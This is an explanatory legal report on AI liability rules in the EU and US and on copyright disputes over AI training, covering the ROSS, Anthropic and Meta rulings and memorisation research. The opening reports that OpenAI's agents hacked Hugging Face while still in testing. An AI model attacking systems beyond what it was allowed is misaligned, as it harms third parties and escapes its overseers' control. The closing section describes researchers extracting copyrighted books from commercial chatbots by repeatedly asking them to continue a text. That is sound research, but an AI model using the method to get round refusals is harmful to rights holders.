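The European Commission withdrew its AI liability proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Interest in the proposal revived after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face would have no claim under the product liability directive because it is a company and the agents were still being tested.

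On 22 October the parties that support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, split in the European Parliament over the issue. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese member of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes, and asked for a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, its main law on AI safety, parts of which are not yet in force. According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had also defended the AI Act as sufficient. But the centre-right is divided, and Axel Voss, one of its German members, is among those who see gaps in the law.

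Van Sparrentak's comparison is weaker than her point about testing, because the new directive already treats a defective chatbot much like a defective charger. Kokalari's reply also omits that the AI Act lets regulators fine companies but creates no right to compensation for people harmed by those companies. Reviving the 2022 text would only partly address either concern, since victims would still have to prove fault.

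### American laws on chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The law excludes customer-service bots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI system if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also publish and follow a protocol for responding to suicidal messages, including referrals to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take measures to prevent sexually explicit images and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

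A person injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The law makes carelessness easier to prove, because a plaintiff can point to a missing protocol instead of arguing about what a reasonable company would have done. But in a case like the Raines', the family would still have to connect the missing protocol to the death.

New York has required a similar suicide protocol since November 2025, but only the state attorney general can enforce it. Washington and Oregon passed companion-chatbot laws in 2026 that allow private suits and take effect in January 2027. Illinois prohibits companies from offering therapy provided by an AI system alone.

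### Federal bills and safe harbours

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would bring federal law closer to Europe's. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. Deployers could also be liable, for instance if they substantially modified a system. The bill would restrict contract terms that waive liability and would allow states to give more protection. Neither chamber of Congress appears to have passed it, and it will lapse if it is not passed before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

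Some other bills would reduce liability for companies that meet certain conditions, an arrangement known as a safe harbour. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their systems, provided the developer publishes details of the model and its known limits and does not act recklessly. The same January deadline applies to this bill. The original version of California's SB 813 would have let private bodies licensed by the state certify AI models, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves against injury claims. The bill does not appear to have become law.

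The best argument for certification is that an expert body can examine a whole system before release, while a jury sees one injury in hindsight. A clear standard would also help small companies that can't afford years of litigation. But certifiers paid by developers would have a reason to be lenient, and a certificate may be out of date after the system is updated. A developer with complete immunity would also have less reason to look for dangers the certifier had missed. It would be safer to let certification create a presumption of reasonable care, which a plaintiff could rebut by showing that the developer knew of a danger and ignored it.

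### Attempts to override state law

The US Constitution lets Congress override state law, a power called pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most laws that regulate AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. A later attempt to attach pre-emption to a defence bill failed. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state's law. Trump also asked for draft legislation that would pre-empt state AI laws but spare those protecting children, which could include parts of SB 243. Congress does not appear to have passed such a law.

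Whether a future federal law would bar injury suits would depend on its wording. The House's ban applied to any state "law or regulation" that regulated AI. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that similar words in a boating statute did not bar tort claims, so a man could sue over the propeller that killed his wife. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), however, it held that a ban on state "requirements" for certain medical devices did bar such claims. Congress could therefore override SB 243 and leave the Raines' negligence claim intact, or eliminate both.

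### Proposals for catastrophic harm

Ordinary liability works poorly when the harm exceeds what a company can pay. A company worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, whether it causes $1 trillion of damage or $50 trillion. A severe enough disaster might also leave no functioning court to hear the case.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes three ways to address this risk. The first is strict liability for training and deploying advanced AI systems, on the theory that these activities are abnormally dangerous, like blasting with explosives. Courts usually apply strict liability only to activities that are uncommon and remain highly dangerous despite reasonable care. Training a frontier model is uncommon, since few companies do it, but whether it is dangerous enough is disputed. Critics also object that developers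 would be liable for all the harm their systems cause while receiving only part of the benefit, which might discourage useful releases.

Weil's second proposal would use punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, to charge a company for the risk of catastrophes too large for it to pay for afterward. Suppose a weakness in a release creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of $10 trillion in damage, and the company and its insurers could pay at most $100 billion. The other $9.9 trillion could not be collected, so the company escapes an expected loss of $990 million. Suppose the same weakness also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller accident with $10 million of damage. To make the company bear that $990 million on average, a court would have to award ten times as much, or $9.9 billion, in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened.

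This award would be 990 times the actual damage. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times compensation would be constitutional. A defender of the proposal could answer that the award reflects a risk the company really took, but the Court has also barred juries from punishing defendants for harm to people outside the case. The size of the award also depends heavily on the experts' risk estimate. If they put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000, the award falls to $990 million. Finally, the method depends on smaller accidents happening first, and they may not if a system behaves well until it can do enormous damage.

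The third proposal is to require developers to carry insurance, with more coverage for models that have more dangerous capabilities. Insurers would have a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. Nuclear power offers a precedent. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor operators to carry insurance but limits their total liability. Operators now also contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Cristian Trout has proposed a similar arrangement for AI developers, with strict but limited liability. However, insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums, and the public would bear any losses above the liability limit.

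California's legislators have come closest to adopting liability for AI catastrophes. In 2024 they passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against disasters such as mass casualties and let the attorney general sue them, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in 2026, SB 3444, would instead have shielded frontier developers from liability for disasters they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published safety reports. It does not appear to have become law. Stanciuc reports that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

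## Is training on copyrighted works fair use in the United States?

No US appeals court has yet decided whether training a generative model on copyrighted works is fair use. Two California trial judges accepted the defence in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, though one thought that many developers would lose to authors with better evidence. The Third Circuit ruled against ROSS Intelligence, but that case concerned a search tool that generated no text. A judge in New York is now considering a much larger group of claims against OpenAI and Microsoft.

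### What ROSS Intelligence copied

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, an online service that lawyers use to find court opinions. Anyone may copy the opinions, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, each of which briefly states one point of law and links to the passage it comes from. Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded ROSS Intelligence to build a competing search engine. A lawyer would type a question in plain English, and the system would return relevant passages from about ten million opinions.

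To train its system to match questions with the passages that answer them, ROSS hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. In the Third Circuit's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) describes how the writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. The passage labelled "great" was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

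ROSS's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes for which the memo question closely resembled the headnote but differed from the text of the opinion. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared the texts and found that for 2,243 headnotes no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. He ruled for Thomson Reuters on those headnotes in February 2025, and the Third Circuit affirmed on 29 September 2026. The appeal came mid-case, so other issues remain for the trial court.

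ROSS argued that the headnotes were too close to the opinions for copyright to protect them. The Third Circuit disagreed, because the editors had to choose which point each headnote would cover, which facts to include and how to word it. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The objection has some force for a sentence that must state a legal rule accurately in under 800 characters, but it would not help a company that trained on novels or textbooks.

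### Why ROSS lost on fair use

ROSS mainly argued that it used the headnotes differently from Westlaw. Westlaw shows them to lawyers, while ROSS's users saw only passages from opinions. The court accepted that training "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). But both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, and the court called ROSS's use minimally transformative at best. At the June hearing, ROSS had conceded that "at some level" the two products were the same to a user, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*.

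ROSS cited two groups of precedents that allow copying behind the scenes. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, let Google scan millions of whole books without permission for a search tool that showed which books contained a phrase, with short snippets of text. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, the Third Circuit answered that Google's tool served a different purpose from the books and could lead people to buy them. ROSS's tool did not send users to Westlaw.

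The other precedents concern software. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a games company copied Sega's code to learn how to make its games run on Sega's console. The Ninth Circuit allowed this because the company had no other way to reach the functional parts of the code, which copyright does not protect. In ROSS's case, the Third Circuit wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." ROSS could have written its questions from ten million free opinions, but it used the headnotes because that was quicker.

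The court's own April 2026 decision in *ASTM v. UpCodes* was harder to distinguish. It held that UpCodes was probably making fair use when it republished, word for word, technical standards that governments had adopted into building codes. Although UpCodes showed the copied text to the public and ROSS used its copies privately, UpCodes was telling people what the law is, and the standards body had failed to prove that it was losing its market. Thomson Reuters had much better proof. The court found market harm because ROSS ran ads comparing itself to Westlaw, its executives hoped customers would use it as a substitute, and some law firms switched.

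ROSS also pointed out that it had copied less than 0.1 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The Third Circuit asked whether ROSS had taken more than it needed, and treated each headnote as a complete work. Bibas had found that this factor favoured ROSS because the public never saw the headnotes. The Third Circuit's stricter approach could matter to developers of generative models, who copy entire books but usually show users very little of them.

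### How far the ruling reaches

The court ruled against ROSS, which had copied a competitor's material to build a replacement for that competitor's product. The court wrote that the company's system "was not a generative AI" and called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". TechSpot's headline, that training an AI on someone else's editorial work isn't fair use, is therefore too broad.

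Its reasoning may still influence other cases. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect pending cases to test it almost immediately. Madigan (2026) presents the copyright owners' view in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Their best point is that the court judged the purpose of training by the finished product. At least in the Third Circuit, a developer can't rely on the difference between extracting patterns from text and reading it. But this helps copyright owners only if the finished product does the same job as their works, and a general-purpose chatbot that writes emails and computer code has much less in common with a novel than ROSS had with Westlaw.

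### The two California rulings

Three authors sued Anthropic for training its Claude models on books, some of which it had bought and scanned, and Judge William Alsup ruled on 23 June 2025. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in a suit that thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, had brought against Meta for training its Llama models on books. Both companies had also downloaded pirated copies. Alsup treated Anthropic's downloads as a separate issue, and Anthropic settled over them.

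The Third Circuit and the two California judges decided the four fair use factors as follows:

| Factor | *Ross* (appeals court, 2026) | *Bartz* (trial court, 2025) | *Kadrey* (trial court, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | Against fair use: same purpose as Westlaw | For: highly transformative | For: highly transformative |
| Nature of the work | Slightly for: published and largely factual | Against: expressive books | Against, but with little weight |
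| Amount copied | Against: more than ROSS needed | For: training reasonably required whole books | For: training reasonably required whole books |
| Effect on the market | Against: a substitute for Westlaw | For: no harm that the law counts | For: no evidence of harm, though dilution could count |
| Result | Not fair use | Training was fair use | Training on these authors' books was fair use |

Alsup compared Claude to an aspiring writer who studies books to create something different. The authors did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their books, and he said the case would have been different if they had. Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative, because people read the authors' books for entertainment or education but use Llama to edit emails, translate, write code and produce stories. The authors in his case could not get Llama to reproduce more than short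 snippets.

The judges also agreed that authors could not count the fees they might have charged for training as a market harm.

### Where the two judges disagree

Alsup and Chhabria disagree about competition from new works that don't copy anyone's words. According to the theory of market dilution, if a model trained on thousands of thrillers helps people produce large numbers of new ones, sales of the old ones may fall.

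Alsup held that such losses don't count. He said the authors' complaint was no different from a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works. In his view, the Copyright Act encourages original works and does not protect authors from competition.

Chhabria called this analogy inapt, saying that teaching children to write is not remotely like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time. He thought dilution would often decide the fourth factor, and with it the whole case, in the authors' favour, however transformative the training was. He expected the effect to vary, since AI-written books might cut deeply into the market for typical romance or spy novels but would probably take few sales from famous authors whose readers want their work in particular.

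Meta won anyway because the authors had barely argued dilution and offered no evidence of it, while Meta's expert had found no effect on sales of their books. Chhabria wrote that his ruling meant only that these plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments, not that Meta's training was lawful. Because the suit was not a class action, the ruling applies only to the thirteen authors. No appeals court appears to have reviewed either judge's decision on training.

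Alsup's analogy has a weakness beyond the one Chhabria identified. A child who reads a library book makes no copy and needs no fair use defence, but a developer does copy the works it trains on. The fourth factor of that defence is "the effect of the use upon the potential market". The U.S. Copyright Office similarly observed in its 2025 report on training that a student cannot claim fair use for copying every book in the library to educate herself. Still, Alsup is right that copyright leaves ideas, facts and styles free for competitors to use, and Chhabria's theory would let authors suppress some competition that uses only those.

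### The cases against OpenAI

The Authors Guild, an organisation for writers, sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a dozen similar cases went to one judge in Manhattan, Sidney Stein, under the name *In re OpenAI*. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked him in September 2026 to decide fair use and related claims without a trial. The publishers alone assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Stein had not ruled by 11 November and appears not to have ruled since.

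On 6 November Stein allowed people and organisations outside the case to file 56 amicus briefs advising the court. Book publishers, record companies, the screenwriters' unions and the economist Joseph Stiglitz supported the plaintiffs. The American Library Association, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the image generator Midjourney and several technology trade groups supported OpenAI and Microsoft. Some filers took no side, including the law professors Pamela Samuelson and Christopher Jon Sprigman.

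The federal government has taken more than one position. OpenAI has quoted 20 briefs that back fair use, including one from the US government. ROSS cited a Justice Department statement during its appeal, but Thomson Reuters replied that it did not support ROSS's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The Copyright Office was far less favourable to developers. In a pre-publication report released in May 2025, it concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. It said that commercial use of vast numbers of works to produce competing expressive content goes beyond established fair use, especially when the developer obtained the works illegally. The administration dismissed the Office's head, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the report appeared, and she challenged this in court.

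Neither view binds Stein, nor do the rulings from California and the Third Circuit. He must follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit, which decided the Google case. His plaintiffs also differ from those in the two California cases. Dilution is harder for a newspaper to argue than for a novelist, because a model can't report an event that nobody has covered. But a chatbot that searches the web can summarise this morning's article for a reader who then doesn't open it, which the plaintiffs would regard as the most direct kind of substitution. The Copyright Office thought this sort of retrieval was less likely than training to be transformative.

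### How broadly should a court describe the purpose?

Two of the amicus briefs set out the main arguments on transformation. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) formally supports neither party but agrees with the developers on most points. He argues that the California rulings applied a two-decade-old principle that copying is fair use if it does not communicate the author's original expression to a new audience and does not cause significant market harm. On this view, the Google case covers training too, since Google copied whole books but communicated little of them. Sag would judge a model by its outputs under realistic conditions, and he thinks it hardly matters whether such a transformative use is commercial.

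The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, replies that training is not transformative, and that a transformative use can be unfair anyway. It relies heavily on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, the 2023 decision in which the Supreme Court said that transformativeness is a matter of degree. Andy Warhol had made a series of silkscreens from Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince, and the Warhol Foundation later licensed one to a magazine. The Court held that the first factor favoured Goldsmith, even if Warhol had given the picture a new meaning, because both images were used to illustrate magazine stories about Prince. The Alliance argues that this decision significantly undermines the older cases that developers rely on.

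The answer depends on how broadly a court describes ROSS's purpose. A narrow description is that ROSS used headnotes to adjust a search program, which is not why people buy Westlaw. A broad one is that ROSS used them to help lawyers find the law, which is what Westlaw sells. Under Sag's principle, ROSS should have done well on the first factor, because its users never saw a headnote. Sag's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025) criticises Bibas's ruling for giving little explanation of why it treated ROSS differently from earlier companies that copied behind the scenes. The Third Circuit's explanation is that those companies were not building substitutes.

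The Supreme Court's Warhol decision makes the broader description easier to defend, since the Court looked at what the finished picture was for. Developers could still win, because a general-purpose model has many uses, and most have nothing to do with the purpose of any particular book. The Copyright Office took a sensible middle position. It thought that training a general model on a large and varied collection would often be transformative, but that the degree depends on what the model does and how the company deploys it. Training would be most transformative for a model used for research or for detecting abusive posts, and least for one that generates outputs substantially similar to the works in its training data.

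A court that follows the Copyright Office would have to consider deployment as well as training. This is a problem for a developer that trains one model and sells it for many purposes, because the same training copies could look fair when one customer builds a translation service and much less fair when another builds a tool that writes romance novels.

### Can authors prove dilution?

The Copyright Office accepted the market dilution theory before Chhabria did. It acknowledged that the theory was new, but reasoned that the statute covers any effect on the potential market, and that the speed and scale of AI generation threaten to dilute the market for works of the same kind as those in the training data.

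Sag objects that copyright gives rights to individual owners and fits poorly with a speculative, collective harm. Suppose a nursing handbook's annual sales fall from 10,000 copies to 7,000 after AI-written handbooks appear. Its author can't simply claim the 3,000 lost sales. If a model trained only on licensed and public-domain material could have produced handbooks nearly as good, her sales might have fallen to 7,600 anyway, and the unlicensed copying would account for only 600 of the lost sales. If the developer had left out only her book, the model would have been practically the same, so the copying of her book by itself may not have reduced her sales at all. Sag cites 2026 research by Zheng Dai and David Gifford on how often image generators' outputs cannot be attributed to particular works in the training data.

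The last step of that argument is the weakest. Every author in the collection could make the same calculation and lose, even if the copying as a whole had destroyed their market. The Supreme Court partly closed this gap in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a case about a rap parody, by saying that courts must also consider what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread. Copying by developers is already widespread, so an author can argue that the right comparison is between models trained on books without permission and models trained on none of those books, which would give the nursing author her 600 sales.

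She would still have to prove the number. Sales may fall because of videos, free websites or a cheaper rival, and courts have little experience estimating what a model would have been like if trained on different data. A judge would probably find sales statistics for a whole genre more persuasive than one author's accounts, particularly if sales fell most where AI-written books were most common. The plaintiffs in New York have had far more time than the authors in California to collect such evidence, and they know from Chhabria's ruling what to look for.

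Sag accepts that what he calls indirect expressive substitution may count in the authors' favor in appropriate circumstances. That would presumably include a system whose outputs replaced identifiable works without repeating their words. He and Chhabria may therefore disagree less than the labels suggest, and mainly about how closely an author must connect the competing outputs to her own work.

### Are lost licence fees a harm?

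A copyright owner can argue that unlicensed training deprived it of the fee the developer would have paid for permission. This argument can be circular, because the developer owes a fee only if the use is not fair. A court that counts the missing fee as a reason to find the use unfair has assumed what it was supposed to decide. Every defendant in a fair use case has avoided paying for something, so on that reasoning the fourth factor would always favour the owner.

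Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count these fees. In the ROSS case, Bibas did count harm to a market for legal training data, as Sag noted when criticizing the ruling. The market in which ROSS competed with Westlaw was enough to decide the factor on appeal.

The Second Circuit has a partial solution, which Stein must apply. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), an oil company photocopied scientific journal articles for its researchers' files. Publishers were already selling photocopying licences through a clearing house. The court counted the lost fees as harm, but only because they came from "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed markets". Under this rule, an owner can't claim harm from losing a fee that nobody would ever pay.

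Later, in *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), the same court refused to count lost licence fees against a publisher that had reproduced concert posters at a small size in a history of the Grateful Dead. The court found the use transformative and held that an owner cannot claim fees from a transformative market merely by showing that it would like to collect them. In Stein's court, a strong finding for OpenAI on the first factor would therefore also undermine the claim to lost fees, though a weaker one might not. In *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), the Second Circuit found a searchable service of television clips somewhat transformative but still not fair, because it deprived Fox of revenue from a market that plainly existed.

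The Copyright Alliance argues that a robust market for training licences now exists, and cites agreements by news, music and image companies. Sag replies that owners can't control markets for transformative uses, that a licence bought to gain access or avoid a lawsuit doesn't establish a broader market, and that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible.

His second reply is the most useful because judges can apply it by looking at the terms of the contracts. Suppose a newspaper receives $20 million a year for its archive, a live feed of new articles and a promise not to sue. That price is weak evidence of what permission to train is worth. If a developer that already holds lawful copies of the same articles pays $5 million for permission alone, that price is much better evidence, though the developer may still be paying to remove a legal risk. The third reply looks too absolute.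 A developer could not find and pay the owner of every web page, but it could negotiate with a few dozen large publishers. The Copyright Office took roughly this view, finding that licensing was feasible for some kinds of work and perhaps not for others, and that lost fees should count where a market exists or is likely to develop.

### Which facts would decide a case about a health chatbot?

Suppose the company behind the health-advice chatbot bought its medical textbooks, scanned them and trained a model on them and a huge collection of web pages. The public uses the chatbot to ask about symptoms and medicines. A textbook publisher sues over the training copies but offers no evidence about sales. The company would probably win under either California judge's reasoning. Changing one fact at a time shows what the publisher would need to win.

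**The product.** The company instead sells a reference tool to hospitals, trains it mainly on the one reference work those hospitals already subscribe to, and advertises it as a cheaper replacement. Several hospitals cancel their subscriptions. This is close to what ROSS did, and the company would probably lose in the Third Circuit. Of all the changes, this one would help the publisher most. The company could reply that its tool writes new sentences and that nobody owns medical facts, but ROSS lost even though its answers contained no protected text either.

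US drug labels are free to read, and many medical articles carry open licences. If the company could have trained an equally good chatbot on these, it would have trouble explaining why it needed the textbooks. Suppose its tests show that a version trained without the textbooks misses 9 per cent of dangerous drug combinations, while a version trained with them misses 4 per cent. That result would support the company's claim that it needed the textbooks, but it would also give the publisher evidence that its books add value that developers might pay for.

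Suppose textbook sales fall by 30 per cent at nursing schools that give every student the chatbot, against 5 per cent at similar schools that don't. Chhabria would probably send such a case to trial, at least if the publisher could also show that training on the textbooks had made the chatbot a better substitute for them. Alsup's reasoning would still favour the company if the chatbot's answers repeated only facts and ideas. Until an appeals court resolves the disagreement, the result might depend on which judge heard the case.

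Four other developers have paid the publisher for licences to train on books they already owned. Neither California judge would have counted the lost licence fee as market harm. Stein could count it if he found training only slightly transformative, and the Copyright Office's approach would favour the publisher.

The fact that a medical textbook is factual would help the company less than it might expect, because ROSS lost even though the second fair use factor slightly favoured it.

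## Does it matter if the works were pirated or the model can reproduce them?

Both can matter, even when training is fair use. A developer may infringe copyright when it acquires the works, when it keeps or distributes a model that contains them, and when its system reproduces them for a user. Fair use may excuse one of these acts but not another. The largest payment so far, Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers, concerned books that the company downloaded from pirate websites.

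### Anthropic's pirated library

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million digital books from pirate collections before it began buying and scanning printed ones. In June 2025, Judge Alsup considered the two libraries separately. He found that the scanning was fair use because Anthropic had paid for each book, destroyed the paper copy and kept one digital replacement. The pirated copies took the place of purchases, and Anthropic meant to keep them indefinitely, including books it had decided not to train on. He therefore ruled that fair use in training did not excuse the whole pirated library.

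Sag argues in his brief in the OpenAI case that a disreputable source should be considered under market harm, not as a separate use. Judge Chhabria took a similar approach to Meta's downloads, which he judged by their ultimate purpose of training.

The difference would matter to a company that downloads a pirated textbook, trains on it and deletes it. On Sag's view, the training purpose favours the company, and the publisher's clearest loss is one sale. Alsup doubted that any company could justify pirating a book it could have bought, whatever it did with the book afterwards. His conclusion is easier to defend when applied to Anthropic, which kept everything, than to a company that deletes its copies. No appeals court appears to have reviewed either approach.

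### The settlement and the arithmetic behind it

Alsup let the authors sue as a class over the downloads, with a trial due in December 2025. Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit to review that decision but settled in August, before the court answered. Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September and has since retired. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) reported that his successor gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

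Anthropic must also destroy the files it took from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval* (2025). The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) records Anthropic's statement that neither collection was in the training data of any language model it released commercially. If that is correct, the company paid $1.5 billion for acquiring and keeping books, not for training its products on them. The authors gave up claims over past copying but can still sue over outputs and over anything Anthropic did on or after 25 August 2025.

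The settlement covers 482,460 works, a small fraction of the seven million files. Each had to have a standard book number and a timely registration with the Copyright Office, because US law generally allows statutory damages only for works registered before the infringement or soon after publication. The number of registered works therefore drives the bill much more than the number of files. Each extra dollar per work adds about half a million dollars to the total:

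| Amount per work | Basis | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| $750 | Ordinary statutory minimum | $362 million |
| About $3,000 | The settlement | $1.45 billion |
| $30,000 | Maximum without wilful infringement | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

The full $1.5 billion comes to $3,109 per work before fees and costs, close to the $3,100 that the authors' lawyer estimated, according to Courthouse News.

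Several authors objected that the settlement was too small. The judge replied that they might have lost at trial, and that a verdict of many billions would also have been risky, since courts have questioned whether the Constitution permits statutory damages on that scale for a large class. The $72 billion figure is therefore a poor forecast of what Anthropic would have paid, but it helps explain why the company settled. At $25 a copy, buying all 482,460 books would have cost about $12 million, less than 1% of the settlement.

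Owners had claimed 91.3 per cent of the works by April 2026. The 350 valid opt-outs left the owners of 1,802 other works free to sue separately. Together, they could seek up to $270 million if they proved wilful infringement of every work. Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports that two law firms left out of the lawyers' fee award have appealed to the Ninth Circuit, but that dispute is about who gets the fees.

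### Torrents and technical locks

Meta faces a further claim because it downloaded books through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system whose users normally upload pieces of a file to others while they download the rest. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* allege that Meta distributed their books in this way. Copyright gives owners a separate right to control distribution, and Chhabria left this claim open when he ruled for Meta on training. There appears to be no decision on it yet.

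Meta can argue that uploading was an unavoidable part of a download made for a fair purpose. This argument seems weaker than its defence of training, because a stranger who receives part of a novel isn't extracting patterns from it, and Meta could have bought the book. But proof is a problem for the authors, who may need to show that Meta uploaded enough of each of their own books to infringe copyright.

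Some copyright owners accuse developers of violating Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing technology that controls access to a copyrighted work and carries statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act. Record companies, for example, have accused the music-generation company Suno of bypassing YouTube's protections to copy songs. A developer that wins on fair use might still be liable under Section 1201, because the Ninth Circuit held in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) that bypassing an access control can be unlawful even without copyright infringement. The Federal Circuit, another appeals court, had earlier required a closer connection to infringement in a case about garage-door openers.

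Many website owners use a file called robots.txt to ask automated programs to stay away. Judge Stein dismissed a section 1201 claim by the publisher Ziff Davis against OpenAI, reasoning that the file does not control access because a program can ignore it.

Plaintiffs have also relied on section 1202 of the same Act, which protects identifying information such as an author's name or a copyright notice. In September 2026, the Ninth Circuit rejected an attempt to expand that provision, according to *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026). Mullin welcomed the ruling on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

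### How researchers measure memorisation

A model has memorised a passage if its weights encode the passage closely enough for someone to recover it. Researchers usually test this by extraction, which means getting the model to output the passage. In the standard test, they take 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a book, give the model the first 50 and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50, or roughly 37 words.

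In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) refined this test by calculating the probability that a model will produce the exact continuation. The probability of a passage is the probability of its first token, multiplied by that of the second given the first, and so on. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 90 per cent, the chance of getting 50 in a row is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5 per cent. At 50 per cent per token, the chance falls to about one in a quadrillion. A passage of this length therefore has a substantial probability only if the model gives nearly every correct token a probability close to 100 per cent.

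The researchers counted a passage as extractable if the model had at least a 0.1 per cent chance of producing it, or one success in a thousand attempts. They repeated the calculation every ten characters through 200 books, on 14 models with public weights. Half the books were a random sample from Books3, a pirated collection, and the rest included bestsellers and books by authors who had sued Meta.

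Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, had memorised nearly all of a few famous ones. The table shows how much of two books the researchers could extract at three levels of probability. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff against Meta.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
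|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The 43.3 per cent in the top row is the share of *Harry Potter* for which entering the preceding 50 tokens would produce the exact continuation at least half the time. Someone would already need the book to extract its text this way. But the researchers also got Llama 3.1 70B to generate a nearly perfect copy of all 304 pages using only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and some ordinary code.

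The researchers checked for false alarms by testing Llama on novels published after its training. Apart from standard copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing came close to the threshold. The study is therefore good evidence of memorisation, but not of how much a model remembers in general, because the researchers deliberately picked half of the books.

The averages that defendants cite can mislead because memorisation varies between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of random passages from Books3, but effectively all of Orwell's *1984*. This variation also hurts plaintiffs who want to sue as a class, since J. K. Rowling has strong evidence about that model while Kadrey has almost none.

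### Do commercial chatbots give up books too?

Companies that run their own models can train them to refuse requests for copyrighted text and can filter their answers. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial systems in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening of a book, asked the system to continue it and kept asking for more. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly.

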